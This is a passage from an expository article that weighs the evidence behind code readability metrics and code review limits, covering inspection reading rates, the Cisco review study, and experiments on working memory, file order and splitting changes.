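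The word "not" can similarly make conditions harder to read, but counting how often it occurs is a poor guide to difficulty. Ajami and colleagues rewrote a single range condition with one, two or four negations. The version with two said that the number was between 0 and 50 but not in either gap, and readers were no slower on it than on the original. The version with one listed everything outside the ranges and put "not" in front of the whole list. Its error rate was the highest of the three, at 35.5 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent for two negations and 18.2 per cent for four. A rule that counted negations would therefore have rated the version with the most errors as the simplest. Readers of that version have to hold a list of four alternatives in mind and then reverse the meaning of all of them.

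Gopstein and colleagues call tiny constructs that people misread "atoms of confusion". The `i++` expression that Dolado and colleagues tested is one example when it appears inside a larger statement. In Java, a program that numbers parcels might contain either of these versions:

```java
// Confusing version
label = count++;

// Rewritten version
label = count;
count = count + 1;
```

If `count` is 5, both versions set `label` to 5 and `count` to 6. A reader of the first version can easily assume that the increase happens first and that `label` is also 6. The second version puts the two steps in the order they happen. Neither version contains a branch, so cyclomatic complexity and Cognitive Complexity stay the same. The second version is clearer but one line longer, so a strict line limit would slightly discourage the improvement.

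A confusing construct can carry a real risk of error while slowing readers only slightly. In the experiment on brain signals, such constructs added only about a second. A team that used reading time alone to decide which patterns matter would probably overlook many of them. It would do better to ban specific patterns, since an automatic checker can find `count++` inside an assignment more reliably than it can judge whether a function is too complex.

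### Names

No structural score measures names either, although Hofmeister and colleagues found that developers located defects 19 per cent faster when names were full words. According to Wyrich and colleagues' description of the experiment, professional C# developers looked for defects in six pieces of code, drawn from a pool of 18 variants. The researchers wrote the code themselves and used full words, abbreviations or single letters as names.

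With single letters, two lines of the parcel function would read `if w > 20:` and `c = c + 10`. The branches and line count stay the same, but the reader has to remember that `w` is the weight and `c` is the cost. People in the experiment had to find something wrong, so it is closer to code review than an experiment that asks them for a program's output. Its main limit is that it compared good full words with shorter forms of the same words. A misleading full word could be worse than a letter, as the method names in `PrimeGenerator` suggest.

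### A limit on nesting or on the total score

The table lists the main effects. The rows on ifs and loops come from Ajami's experiment and can be compared with one another fairly directly. The other two rows come from different tasks, so their percentages show only roughly how large the effects are.

| Change | Reading time | Wrong answers | Cyclomatic complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the indentation | 113% to 179% longer | From 3% to 17% | Same |
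| Replace a chain of ifs with an arithmetic loop | 155% longer | From 17.5% to 32.5% | Falls |
| Nest the ifs more deeply | 20% to 25% longer | Up to 25%, from 17.5%, possibly by chance | About the same |
| Make a loop count down | 27% longer | From 22.5% to 34.1% | Same |
| Start or stop a loop at an unusual point | No clear change | From 22.5% to 38.5% | Same |
| Use full words as names | 19% faster | Not compared here | Same |

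These results are evidence against using a total score to decide whether a short function is readable. Most of the changes leave cyclomatic complexity unchanged, and replacing the chain with a loop lowers it while making the code much slower to read. Cognitive Complexity would increase with the deeper nesting, but it would also be lower for the loop than for the chain. A team could therefore bring a function under a limit of 10 or 15 by replacing a chain with a loop, the change that slowed the readers in Ajami's study most.

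A limit on nesting has better experimental support, because researchers have changed the nesting and found that readers slowed down. The programmer can also see which lines caused the warning, whereas a complexity total of 16 could come from almost anywhere in the function. But the slowdown was moderate, and the researchers compared only a few arrangements of one small problem. They did not time readers on the same logic at two, three, four and five levels, so their results don't support setting the limit at any particular depth.

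How a programmer meets a nesting limit also matters. Rewriting a deep tree of tests as a chain that checks the cases in order made reading faster. When the same tree was moved into nested brackets inside one condition, readers gave wrong answers about a quarter of the time. A checker that counts nesting levels will accept either version, so somebody still has to read the result.

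## Limits on the size and speed of a code review

The usual advice is to review no more than 200 to 400 lines at once, at under 500 lines an hour, and to stop after 60 to 90 minutes. These numbers come mainly from a study that a maker of review software published in 2006. Recommended reading speeds go back to the formal inspections that IBM developed in the 1970s.

### Reading rates in formal inspections

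In a formal inspection, a small team meets to look for errors in a finished piece of work. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes how IBM ran these meetings. Fagan considered four people a good team size: a moderator, the program's designer, the programmer who wrote the code, and a tester. Everyone first studied the code alone. At the meeting, one member talked the others through the logic, covering every branch at least once, while the moderator noted the errors they found. The team left the repairs for later because Fagan thought teams worked best with one objective at a time.

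He gave reading rates for two kinds of program. The last column of the table combines them into one rate for all the time each person spends on the code.

| Program | Preparation (lines per hour) | Meeting (lines per hour) | Both together (lines per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system code | 125 | 150 | 68 |
| Business application in COBOL | 709 | 539 | 306 |

For example, 100 lines of operating-system code take each person 48 minutes to prepare and 40 minutes to discuss. The COBOL figures exclude comments and come from one program of 4,439 statements at the insurer Aetna, where the inspectors read about four to six times as fast as Fagan advised for system code. Inspections of the design and code still found 82 per cent of all the errors known by the end of the program's first six months in use. One program is weak evidence, but the result suggests that a safe reading speed depends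 heavily on what the code does.

Fagan called his rates for system code conservative and offered them as a starting point for schedules, which each project could adjust as it built up its own records. He did not present his rates as the fastest speeds at which people can find errors. In *Inspections in Application Development* (1977), a manual for its customers, IBM also told each site to adapt the time estimates to its own conditions.

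The limit on session length has a similar origin. Fagan wrote that most teams become less efficient after two hours and recover after doing different work for a while, so he advised sessions of at most two hours and allowed two a day. At 150 lines an hour, two sessions cover 600 lines. Preparation takes another 4.8 hours, so inspecting 600 lines of system code in a day would take each person almost nine hours.

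### NASA's inspection records

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory adopted a version of Fagan's method in 1987. *An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections* (Kelly, Sherif and Hops, 1990) examined the laboratory's first 203 inspections. Only 34 covered code, and the rest covered requirements, designs and test documents, so the researchers measured size in pages. Teams with more pages to inspect found fewer defects per page.

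The laboratory limited every meeting to two hours, however, so a team with 40 pages had to go twice as fast as a team with 20. These records therefore cannot separate the effect of size from that of speed. Kelly and colleagues also concluded that adding pages reduces the number of defects found, but their graph shows only defects per page. A team that found 0.8 defects per page in 20 pages and 0.5 per page in 40 would find 16 defects in the shorter document and 20 in the longer one.

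Shull and Seaman's *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters* (2008) tested whether inspections found more defects when they followed NASA's guidelines on reading speed, meeting length and team size. It used data from 2,529 inspections across 81 NASA projects. Before 1995, inspections at the recommended reading speed found an average of 15.6 defects, compared with 7.4 for the others. From 1995 onwards, the averages were 4.4 and 4.1, a difference that chance could easily explain.

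The later result is a more independent test, because NASA based its guidelines on inspection data from the early 1990s that may overlap with the older group. But only 23 of the later inspections kept to the recommended speed, so Shull and Seaman could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

Across both periods combined, inspections at the recommended, slower speed found more defects per page but fewer per hour of effort. A team that writes flight software may be willing to spend the extra time per defect, but a team with far more code than it has time to inspect slowly might find more defects in total by reading faster and covering more of it.

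The data supported the guideline on meeting length less well. Reviewers found an average of 23.6 defects in inspections that lasted more than two hours and 7.1 in shorter ones. They also found more defects per page in the longer inspections, but fewer per hour of effort, perhaps because they got tired or had already found the easy defects. There were only 36 longer inspections, and Shull and Seaman suspected that some were really several short meetings added together.

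Shull and Seaman also plotted the results to look for natural thresholds, such as a meeting length beyond which the number of defects stopped rising. Most of the plots had no obvious threshold.

### The Cisco study

Most teams now use a lighter kind of review, in which a colleague reads the change on a screen and writes comments, without a meeting. Smart Bear Software (now SmartBear), founded by Jason Cohen, sold a tool for such reviews called Code Collaborator and studied the tool's use at Cisco Systems. *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, published on AgileConnection, is Smart Bear's own short account of the results.

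For ten months, 50 Cisco developers reviewed every change to MeetingPlace, a teleconferencing product, before it entered the shared code. Their 2,500 reviews covered 3.2 million lines. The developers worked in San Jose, Boulder, Hyderabad and Budapest, Cohen told the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's. The review tool showed the old and new code side by side and recorded the number of lines, the time people spent and the defects they logged. An author could submit a change only after all the reviewers agreed that no defects remained.

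The blog post *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* quotes the fuller account in Smart Bear's book and explains how the company counted defects. The tool's defect records were not fully reliable, so the researchers picked 300 reviews at random and read the discussions. They counted a defect for every code change that would not have happened without the review, so a clearer variable name could count as much as a fault that loses a customer's data.

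The sampled reviews found an average of 32 defects per thousand lines, but 61 per cent of them found none. The defect figures therefore rest on about 117 reviews in which somebody found something. Smart Bear drew three main limits from the study:

- **Size:** review under 200 lines at a time, and never more than 400.
- **Speed:** read under 300 lines an hour for the best results, and under 500 in any case.
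- **Time:** spend less than 60 minutes on a review, and never more than 90.

Cisco's developers often went far over Smart Bear's limit of 400 lines per change. Their 2,500 changes contained 3.2 million lines, but would have contained only one million if each had been 400 lines long. At least 2.2 million lines were therefore in changes over the limit.

The evidence for the size limit is a graph in which changes of under 200 lines often had several times the average defect density. Smart Bear's accounts of the study differ on where density starts to fall. The AgileConnection article puts the boundary at 200 lines and claims that the data show exactly where it is, while a later Smart Bear white paper says that density drops off considerably beyond 300. This discrepancy casts doubt on the claim of an exact boundary.

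Smart Bear reported that reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines an hour found more defects per line than average. Above 450 lines an hour, reviewers found fewer defects per line than average in 87 per cent of cases.

The article derives the time limit from the other two, arguing that if nobody should review more than 400 lines, or go faster than 400 lines an hour, nobody should review for more than an hour. This does not follow, because a maximum speed sets a minimum time. Someone who reads 400 lines at 200 lines an hour obeys both limits and takes two hours. The book claims that the rate at which reviewers find defects drops sharply after 60 to 90 minutes, which would directly support the time limit. But it also says that this rate was constant whatever the circumstances, which is hard to reconcile with the first claim.

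Smart Bear had a commercial interest in the results and has used the study on a web page that promotes the tool. Ganssle, a consultant who reviewed the book favourably, noted that it promotes the product but keeps the sales material to the last chapter. The conflict of interest matters most for the book's claim that reviewers using the tool found defects seven times as fast as formal inspections do. Cisco ran no formal inspections alongside the study, so Smart Bear compared its figures with published results from other companies and other code. The company had less to gain from exaggerating the size limit, so the limit is more likely to be a mistake of interpretation.

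### What fewer defects per line can mean

The size graph plots the defects that reviewers found per thousand lines, not the share of existing defects they found. A reviewer who finds three defects an hour and always stops after an hour will find fewer defects per thousand lines in a larger change, because the same three defects are divided by more lines.

| Lines in the change | Defects found in an hour | Defects found per thousand lines |
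|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 30 |
| 200 | 3 | 15 |
| 400 | 3 | 7.5 |
| 600 | 3 | 5 |

The reviewer's score for the largest change is a sixth of her score for the smallest, although she is equally good at finding defects in every minute of every review. The steep drop comes from dividing by the number of lines, which also distorts the defect densities of small and large modules.

The Cisco results fit this explanation well. Smart Bear's book says to expect about 15 defects an hour and reports that 94 per cent of reviews found fewer than 20 an hour, whatever their size. A few reviews of small changes had especially high rates. The blog post also points out that if reviewers find defects at a steady rate, they will find fewer per line in a large change. The rate was not truly steady, since most reviews found nothing, but the published figures give little sign that reviewers found fewer defects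 per hour in large changes than in small ones.

Smart Bear's original explanation was also about time. The AgileConnection article says that a reviewer doesn't want to spend weeks on a review, so she inevitably does a worse job on each file. SmartBear's *Best Practices for Code Review* later cited the same study but gave a different reason, that "the brain can only effectively process so much information at a time". The online textbook *Modern Code Review* goes further and describes the limits as "rigid numerical limits to human code comprehension". Atlassian's *Code review best practices* says that most bugs are found in the first 200 lines, but the graph compares changes of different sizes and doesn't show where within a change defects are found.

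SmartBear's later page also says that reviewing 200 to 400 lines over 60 to 90 minutes should uncover 70 to 90 per cent of the defects. Calculating that percentage requires knowing how many defects the reviewers missed, but the Cisco graph contains only the ones they found.

Large changes may also contain fewer defects per line in the first place. If a programmer renames a function that the program calls in 600 places, the change is long but there is little to get wrong. Smart Bear accepted a similar explanation for another result. In about 15 per cent of the reviews, authors had added notes to guide the reviewer, and these reviews found hardly any defects. The notes might have lulled reviewers into agreeing with the author, or authors might have found their own mistakes while writing them. Smart Bear read a sample of the discussions, saw reviewers arguing with the notes and looking at other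 parts of the code, and decided that the authors had found the mistakes first. It therefore attributed low defect density to better code when changes were annotated, but to reviewers missing defects when changes were large. Both interpretations could be right, but the density figures cannot establish either.

The explanation determines whether splitting a change will help. If the reviewer in the table gets her 600 lines as six changes of 100 lines but still spends only an hour in total, she will find three defects, as before. If she spends an hour on each change, she will find 18, because she has worked six times as long. Splitting helps without extra time only if a large change makes her worse at finding defects in the lines she reads.

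An experiment could test whether reviewers miss defects in large changes because they have too little time or because the size overloads them. Researchers would plant defects in 400 lines of code and randomly assign reviewers to three groups. The first would review the code as a single change for an hour a day over four days. The second would review it as four changes of 100 lines, spending an hour on one each day. The third would review the single change for only one hour. If only time matters, the first two groups should find the same share of the defects and the third should find far fewer. If size overloads reviewers, the first group should do worse than the second despite having the same time. Some of the defects should depend on code in two places, because reviewers who see only one part of a change at a time can miss them.

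Company records could also help if they included the time spent on each file and the defects that surfaced later. If reviewers simply run out of time, the missed defects should be mostly in files they hardly looked at. If large changes overload them, they should also miss more defects in files they read as slowly as they would in a small change.

### Reading speed and the skill of the reviewer

Speed limits have better support than size limits, although Cisco's comparison of fast and slow reviews has a weakness. Writing up a defect takes time, so finding defects makes a review slower. Suppose a reviewer reads 200 lines in 20 minutes and spends five minutes describing each defect. If she finds none, the tool records a speed of 600 lines an hour. If she finds four, the review takes 40 minutes and the recorded speed drops to 300 lines an hour, even though she read the code at the same speed.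 Skilled reviewers may also choose to work more slowly, in which case their skill could explain some of the apparent benefit of a slower pace.

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, studied records from the Personal Software Process, a method in which programmers log their own time and defects as they work. The two data sets covered 371 and 246 programs. Review speed affected the share of defects removed, even after the researchers accounted for each developer's ability and other features of the work. Developers who kept to the recommended 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects in their code and nearly two-thirds of those in their designs.

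Because this measure is a share of the defects present, it does not fall automatically when a program gets longer. The adjustment for ability also matters, because Paulk (2005), in *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, had found that programmers' ability affected the quality of their programs but their years of experience did not. With an adjustment only for experience, an effect of ability could therefore have looked like an effect of reading slowly.

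The result is harder to apply to teams because these developers reviewed their own programs, alone. A colleague may need longer than the author, who already knows what the code is supposed to do. But an author who has misunderstood the requirements is likely to misunderstand them again during the review. The programs also came from training courses, so the result does not show how fast someone can safely review a change to a large system that other people wrote.

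Kemerer and Paulk tested an existing recommendation to review no more than 200 lines of code an hour and found that it worked. Their result does not show that people start missing defects at that speed, and reviewers who stayed within the limit still missed a large share. The study also did not assign review speeds at random, so the time developers spent dealing with defects could still explain part of the relationship between speed and missed defects.

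Team inspections need records that link each meeting to the defects found later. *A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction* (1988) used such data from Bell Labs, combining several hundred code inspections with the results of later testing. The paper models how the effort spent per thousand lines relates to an inspection's effectiveness, and uses the model to recommend preparation times and reading speeds. A team could do the same with its own code, as Fagan had suggested.

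Even without an exact limit, the recommended speeds help with planning. A 1,000-line change takes five hours to review at 200 lines an hour, and two hours at SmartBear's recommended maximum of 500. A reviewer who approves it after 15 minutes has gone through it at 4,000 lines an hour, eight times that maximum. The AgileConnection article suggests that anyone going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

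### How large a change may be in practice

In *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?*, Kudrjavets and Rastogi (2023) found few numerical limits in software projects' written guidance. Google tells its developers that 100 lines is usually a reasonable size for a change and 1,000 lines is usually too large, and leaves the wide range in between to their judgement. The Linux project limits changes to its stable releases to 100 lines, but this rule probably also protects released systems from disruption, so it is weak evidence of how much a reviewer can read. LLVM, Chromium and PostgreSQL ask for changes that are "isolated", "reasonable" or "small" and leave developers to decide what that means.

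Kudrjavets and Rastogi also surveyed 75 developers in 2022, 62 per cent of whom had more than ten years' experience. The median answer for the largest change they would accept for review was 800 lines, twice SmartBear's maximum. This surprised the researchers, because the advice they had collected consistently favoured small changes. Answers from company and open-source developers did not differ significantly.

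The survey measured what developers will tolerate, which may be more than they can review well. Someone who agrees to review 800 lines may plan to skim most of them, or may be thinking of routine edits. Opinions also vary widely. Kudrjavets and Rastogi quote a developer from another survey who could not review more than 50 changed lines well. They had worked on projects where changes of thousands of lines were normal, and on others where authors had to split anything over 20 to 30 lines.

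Open-source projects have reasons other than limited human attention to keep changes small. In *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects*, Rigby, German and colleagues (2014) examined the review policies of 25 projects and the records of six large ones, including Linux and the Apache web server. They found that experts gave quick, regular feedback on small changes in areas they knew well. Mockus and colleagues had earlier found that changes at Apache and Mozilla were smaller than those in the commercial projects they studied. By comparison, reviews at Cisco averaged 1,280 lines, though a few very large changes may have raised that average.

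According to Rigby and colleagues, open-source reviewers expect a change to be small, independent and complete. To keep changes independent, a programmer should not fix a bug and reindent a large section of code in the same change, because the reviewer would have to pick out the few lines that matter from hundreds that do not. Reviewers also do not want to judge half of a solution, so the need for completeness limits how far the programmer can divide the work. A 300-line change that does one job may therefore be easier to review than three 100-line pieces that make sense only together.

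### Size and missed defects in the field

Field studies generally support smaller changes, but many count comments instead of defects. Kudrjavets and Rastogi cite research in which larger changes received more comments and went through more rounds of revision. They also cite dos Santos and Nunes, who found that larger size harmed every outcome they treated as a sign of an effective review. These two findings are compatible if comments increase more slowly than lines do. A 600-line change with nine comments has received more feedback than a 100-line change with four, but much less per line.

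The number of review comments is also a poor measure of how many defects a review finds. A study by Czerwonka and colleagues found that only about 15 per cent of reviewers' comments at Microsoft pointed to a possible defect. A large change could attract many comments about style while a serious defect went unnoticed.

*Modern Code Review* supports the 400-line rule with a 2025 study by Mariotto and colleagues of 212,687 pull requests from 82 open-source projects. According to the textbook, between 66 and 75 per cent of the defects that reviewers detected were in pull requests of 200 to 400 lines. This does not show that reviewers work best at that size, because if 70 per cent of the code arrived in pull requests of that size, they would contain about 70 per cent of the detected defects even if size made no difference. Testing the rule would require knowing how much code was in each size group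 and how many defects reviewers missed there.

In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) compared 516 reviews that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one, all from Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system. They identified the missed defects by starting from later security fixes and tracing the faulty lines back to the changes that introduced them. This avoids the main problem with the Cisco graph, because every change they compared contained a known defect that reviewers either caught or missed.

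Each additional directory (folder) that a change touched lowered the odds that reviewers would catch the defect by about a quarter, and the number of directories was the strongest predictor in the researchers' statistical model. Reviews that lasted longer were more likely to catch the defect, but the researchers measured the time from the start of a review to its end, including any days when nobody was reading. The result is therefore weak evidence about reading speed.

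The kind of defect mattered too. Reviewers caught all 53 uses of functions known to be dangerous, which someone can recognise from a line or two. They caught only 3 of the 65 defects in which a program used a resource after it had expired or been released. Spotting these usually requires knowledge of code elsewhere. The way the defects were collected probably exaggerates the difference. Paul and colleagues found the caught defects by searching review comments for 105 words, including the names of some dangerous functions, so the search was especially likely to find reviews that caught those functions. They found the missed defects in a separate database of security bugs.

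Their results do not support a particular limit on lines. The number of changed lines correlated so strongly with the numbers of files and directories that the researchers kept only directories in the model. Changes that touch many directories may be harder to review because they are long, because they are scattered, or both. If scattering is the main problem, a limit of 400 lines would block a 500-line change to one directory but allow a riskier 60-line change spread across six.

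## How reviewers read a change, and what working memory has to do with it

Many of the security defects that Chromium OS reviewers missed were probably delocalised, meaning that a reader can spot them only by combining separate pieces of code. The reader must remember one piece while reading the next, so working memory may limit what she finds. People also often cite limited working memory to explain the advice to review no more than 200 to 400 lines at once.

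### One mistake in two files

Suppose the parcel shop starts to show prices at its online checkout, in a change that touches two files:

```python
# rates.py
def shipping_cost(weight, express, member):
    ...

# checkout.py
price = shipping_cost(parcel.weight, order.is_member, order.is_express)
```

The function takes the express option second and the membership third, but the call passes them the other way round. Neither file looks wrong by itself, and Python accepts the call because both values are true or false. Under the shop's original rules, a member who sends a 25-kilogram parcel by ordinary post then pays 30 euros instead of 12.

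A reviewer can see a local defect, by contrast, without looking anywhere else. For example, if a line in `rates.py` added 3 euros directly below the comment "discount for members", the code would contradict the comment.

A reviewer who reads `rates.py` first can notice the swapped values only if she still remembers the order of the three inputs when she reaches `checkout.py`, or if she suspects the call and scrolls back. If she reads four other files in between, she has to remember the order while working out what those files do. Working memory should therefore matter more for delocalised defects than for local ones.

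### An experiment with 50 reviewers

Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli tested this prediction in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (2019). Fifty people, 46 of them professional developers, finished the experiment in a median time of 84 minutes. Each reviewed a small change and then two large ones, all from jEdit, an open-source text editor that none of them had worked on. They saw the old and new code side by side on a website and could scroll and search freely.

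The code already contained a few defects, and the researchers added more to bring the total to 22. The defects ranged from misspelled messages to a forgotten adjustment in a complicated algorithm. Six were delocalised, and three of those were swapped inputs like the one in the parcel example. The line counts in this table cover the new version of the code as it first appeared on the screen, including a few unchanged lines around each edit. The reading speeds are calculated from the line counts and average times.

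| Change | Files | Lines | Cyclomatic complexity | Defects (delocalised) | Average share found | Average time | Lines per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 31 | 12 | 3 (1) | 59% | 8.5 min | about 220 |
| Large A | 7 | 490 | 57 | 9 (2) | 35% | 23.9 min | about 1,230 |
| Large B | 7 | 233 | 83 | 10 (3) | 35% | 26.9 min | about 520 |

After the reviews, 45 participants took a memory test. They solved short sums, saw a letter after each one, and had to recall the letters in order at the end of each series of three to seven letters. Each correct letter earned a point, up to 50. Scores ranged from 17 to 50 with a median of 45, so half the group scored within five points of the maximum, which makes a relationship between memory and reviewing harder to detect.

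Baum and colleagues set out their main hypotheses in advance and also looked for other patterns in the data. Those other patterns are exploratory and need a new experiment to confirm them.

| Question | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do people with better working memory find more defects of all kinds? | Hypothesis, not confirmed | Correlation of 0.05 |
| Do they find more delocalised defects? | Hypothesis, confirmed | Correlation of 0.24 |
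| Are swapped inputs harder to find in a larger change? | Hypothesis, confirmed | 76% found in the small change, 32% to 40% in large change A |
| Does a better order of presentation change how many defects people find per hour? | Hypothesis, not confirmed | Differences small enough to be due to chance |
| Do people who take longer find more? | Exploratory | About one more defect for every 15 extra minutes |
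| Do people with weaker memory lose more when the change is large? | Exploratory | No detectable difference |

### Memory and delocalised defects

The figure of 0.24 is a Kendall correlation. It means that, leaving out ties, the reviewer with the better memory score found more delocalised defects in about 62 out of 100 pairs of reviewers. For local defects the correlation was −0.01, so memory scores did not help predict who would find them.

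The parcel example suggests this pattern, but the evidence for it is modest. It comes from six delocalised defects, half of them of a single type, and the researchers did not plan a test of whether the two correlations differ. In their plot of the results, people with low memory scores found few delocalised defects, while people with high scores found anything from none to most of them. Baum and colleagues suggest that a good memory may be necessary for finding many such defects but is not enough.

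The correlation between review time and delocalised defects found was 0.44, almost twice that for working memory. But participants chose how long to spend, so careful people may have taken longer, and writing up a defect also takes time. Participants who reviewed code regularly also tended to find more delocalised defects. A team that wants to catch these defects therefore has little reason to choose reviewers by memory score, and the result made Baum and colleagues optimistic about reviewers with average memories.

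### Why people found less in the larger changes

To compare changes of different sizes fairly, the researchers looked at one type of defect, swapped inputs. Of 50 reviewers, 38 found the swap in the small change. Change A contained two swaps, and 25 people reviewed it as their first large change. Nine of them found the first swap and eight found the second. Ten people found the swap in the small change but missed the first swap in change A, and nobody did the reverse. A result this one-sided is very unlikely to be due to chance.

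The experiment cannot show that size itself caused the difference, because people also read the larger changes much faster. They read the small change at about 220 lines an hour and change A at about 1,230. The Cisco and NASA records have the same problem, since larger reviews there also tended to be faster. Cash prizes may have encouraged speed in the experiment, because the researchers drew the winners from people who found more defects per hour than the median.

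Tiredness is a less likely explanation. Everyone reviewed the small change first, but people did about as well on the swaps in change A when it was their third review as when it was their second. They did speed up overall, averaging 30 minutes on the first large change and 21 on the next. They found fewer defects in the later review (3.0 instead of 3.7) but slightly more per hour.

If large changes overload working memory, they should hinder reviewers with weaker working memory the most. Baum and colleagues looked for this effect and found nothing close to statistical significance, but with only 45 participants they could have missed a moderate effect. They could not tell whether reviewers of the large changes had been overloaded or had chosen to put in less effort.

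The two large changes also cast doubt on line count as a measure of a reviewer's burden. Change A had more than twice as many lines as change B, and a 400-line limit would have blocked only A. Yet reviewers found 35 per cent of the defects in each and spent about three minutes less on A. Much of A was code the programmer had moved, while B had more branches and a more complicated algorithm.

### The order of the pieces

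If reviewers miss delocalised defects because they forget one piece before they reach the other, a review tool could help by showing related pieces together. Baum's team had earlier proposed a theory of which orders are better for reading a change, based on observations and surveys of developers. Its main rule is to keep related parts as close together as possible, ideally on the screen at the same time. The second is to show information before the reader needs it, such as a function's definition before a call to it. If the two rules conflict, keeping related parts together takes priority. The tool should treat closely related parts as one unit when it arranges the rest, and should group them by rules that the reader can understand.

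Suppose a third part of the parcel change corrects some help text. Showing the help text before or after both the definition and the call is better than showing it between them. The theory gives no reason to prefer either of these two orders, because both keep the definition and the call together.

In the experiment, each participant saw the two large changes in different kinds of order. For 18 people, both the best and the worst order kept each file in one piece. They found a median of 8.7 defects an hour with the best order and 5.5 with the worst, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in nine. Another 18 people saw orders that could mix parts of different files. Their median was higher with the best order, but their average was slightly higher with the worst.

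The researchers had calculated that they needed at least 60 participants, but they had only 50, in three separate groups. The results are therefore too uncertain to support or reject the theory. Reviewers did tend to notice the difference. Twenty-six rated the change in the worse order as more complicated, 13 rated the other one as more complicated, and 11 saw no difference.

### Files at the end of the list

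GitHub and Gerrit, another review tool, list the files in a change alphabetically, so a reviewer sees the call in `checkout.py` before the definition in `rates.py`. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) describes a controlled experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which 106 people reviewed code. Participants were more likely to find a bug in the first file than in the last, and they spent less time on later files. Other researchers found that in real projects, files near the top of the list also receive more comments.

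In a study by Bouraffa and colleagues, 44.6 per cent of reviewers departed from the alphabetical order of the file list, often starting with the largest edits, the tests or the files that the author's description mentioned. In an earlier survey of 1,355 developers by Rahman and colleagues, only 10.2 per cent considered alphabetical order the best. Two-thirds of reviewers wanted tools that group files by how they depend on one another or let people choose the order. Baum's inconclusive results are a reason to test such tools before expecting them to catch more defects.

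In September 2026, Rahman's team published an analysis of whether reviewers miss more bugs in files that come later in a pull request. They used 330,343 pull requests that each changed at least two files, from 182 open-source projects. For files that were changed again, the team checked whether the next change was a bug fix, judging by words such as "bug", "fix" or "fail" in its description. If it was, they assumed that the earlier review had missed a bug. By this measure, reviewers missed a bug in 56.7 per cent of files in first position and 61.5 per cent of files in position 30.

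The trend is small, and position may not be its cause. Files in position 30 come only from changes with at least 30 files, while first files come from changes of every size, so the trend may partly reflect the size of the change. Alphabetical order may also put certain kinds of file near the top, such as shared code in a folder called `core`. The researchers did not adjust for how complex a file was or how often programmers edited it. Fregnan's experiment is better evidence that position matters, because the experimenters controlled what people reviewed.

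Rahman's team also found that each additional file in a change lowered the odds of any given file receiving a comment by about 8.7 per cent, so adding ten files cuts the odds by about 60 per cent. Files that later needed a bug fix had received slightly more comments than the others. Difficult files probably attract both comments and bugs, and might have had even more bugs without the comments, so this doesn't mean that comments are useless.

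### Can a change be too small?

Most surprisingly, Rahman and colleagues found in the same data that more than 60 per cent of files in two- or three-file changes next needed a bug fix. The figure was above 59 per cent for the largest changes, but only 35.1 per cent for changes with ten files. They suggest that very small changes leave reviewers without enough context to judge whether the code is correct, while very large ones spread their attention too thinly.

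Lack of context is a plausible problem. If the shop's programmer submitted `checkout.py` in one change and `rates.py` in another, a reviewer of the first would see the call without the definition and could easily miss the swap. For a similar reason, open-source reviewers ask for changes that are complete as well as small.

But the percentages cover only files that somebody changed again, so they depend on how often programmers edit files for reasons other than fixing bugs. Suppose programmers return to 10 of 100 files from small changes and fix bugs in 6 of them, a rate of 60 per cent. They return to 20 of 100 files from ten-file changes and fix bugs in 7, a rate of 35 per cent. The small changes look almost twice as risky, even though the ten-file changes left bugs in more files. Many small changes may also be bug fixes themselves, made to troublesome files that soon need another fix.

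The result does not contradict the advice on lines either, because a two-file change can contain 20 lines or 2,000. Rahman and colleagues warn against treating ten files as a target. Their finding is a reason to doubt that splitting a change always makes it safer, which an experiment has tested more directly.

### Splitting a change by purpose

A tangled change combines edits that have different purposes. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2019), di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues gave 28 developers and graduate students about 100 lines of edits in seven files of a small Java game. Some edits changed how one of the player's enemies chose its moves, and the rest moved code that all the enemies shared into one place. Half the participants received all the edits in a single pull request, and the other half a separate pull request for each purpose. Before reviewing, everyone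 added three small features to the game to get to know its code.

The researchers had planted three defects. The 14 people in each group could therefore have found 42 between them.

| Outcome | One tangled change | Two separate changes |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Average review time | 14.2 min | 13.4 min |

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant (p = 0.03), and it would not have been after correcting for the three kinds of comment the researchers compared. Screen recordings showed that people with separate changes more often opened related files to find out how the code fitted together, which may explain why they were less likely to mistake correct code for a defect.

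Splitting did not help reviewers find more defects, but the experiment was too small to rule out a benefit. The results are compatible with a true effect from about 0.8 fewer to 0.4 more defects per reviewer. The tangled change was only about 100 lines long, well below the usual size limits, so a benefit might appear only in larger changes. Still, both groups read the same code in about the same time, which makes this a useful test of whether splitting helps by itself. Di Biase and colleagues recommend separating unrelated edits, and the drop in false alarms gives teams some reason to do so even if they catch no more defects.

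### Checklists

A checklist could reduce what a reviewer has to remember by listing what to look for. Researchers tested this with the same three jEdit changes and 67 professional Java developers, most of whom had little reviewing experience. One group had no aid, and another had a list of 18 checks. For the third group, the website went through the same checks step by step and highlighted the code each one applied to.

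Participants found only 12.5 per cent of the defects in the small change, 7.5 per cent in large change A and 2.4 per cent in large change B. They found so few that the experiment could hardly detect differences between the three groups. The plain checklist seemed to help with change B, where people who used it also reported a lower mental workload. The step-by-step version seemed to help with the small change but not with the large ones, and it added about half an hour to the session.

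Even these weak benefits may be smaller in ordinary work. The researchers made sure that at least one checklist item related to each defect in the code, but a team writing a checklist doesn't know which mistakes the next change will contain. In the small change, reviewers who reported a higher workload found more defects. Making a review feel easier therefore doesn't always improve it, since some of the effort may go into understanding the code.

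### From limited memory to a limit on lines

People who defend a fixed line limit by appealing to working memory need an argument like this:

1. Working memory holds only a few items at once.
2. To find defects, a reviewer must hold the change in working memory.
3. Every line takes up about the same amount of room.
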